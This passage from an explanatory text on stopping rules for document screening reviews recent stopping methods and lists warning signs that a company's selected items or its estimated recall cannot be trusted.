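Some recent work gives up the guarantee or changes the target. Bin-Hezam (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trains a single stopping model that works at several recall targets and lets users trade recall against cost. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) argues that rules like that of Lewis and colleagues ignore the cost of certification, and proposes stopping when further reading is no longer worth the cost to the person making the decision. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) similarly monitors whether the evidence is already sufficient for the decision. Stopping on these grounds is sensible if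 the company wants to know whether its chargers overheat, since 20 reports may settle that and another 50 would change nothing. It doesn't help much if the company wants to know what kinds of danger its classifier overlooks.

*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 published reviews in which software excluded records that no person had read, and 57 of them did not state a stopping criterion.

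### Warning signs

A company should distrust its selection, or the recall it calculated from it, if any of these is true:

- The estimated recall is 100%, and nobody has calculated how many missed items the sample still allows (about three times the number of unselected items, divided by the number of random labels among them).
- Nobody labelled a random sample of the unselected items, or a keyword or score cutoff gave some items no chance of selection.
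- One label accounts for a large part of the estimated class. In the sample of 300 and 200, a single missed report supplies 245 of an estimated 445, so a specialist should re-read that message before anyone uses the result.
- The classifier flags a much smaller share of the reports from another source, such as telephone calls, than the estimated recall implies.
- The strategy finds about as many positives as random selection would (BM/N on average), which suggests that its score carries no information about the class.
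- The hit rate is high, but nearly all the positives resemble the examples or keywords that started the search.
- The estimate of M changes greatly when the company repeats the draw, or when it adds a few dozen random labels.
- Somebody stopped labelling because the estimate had reached the target, or drew a second audit sample because the first one had failed.
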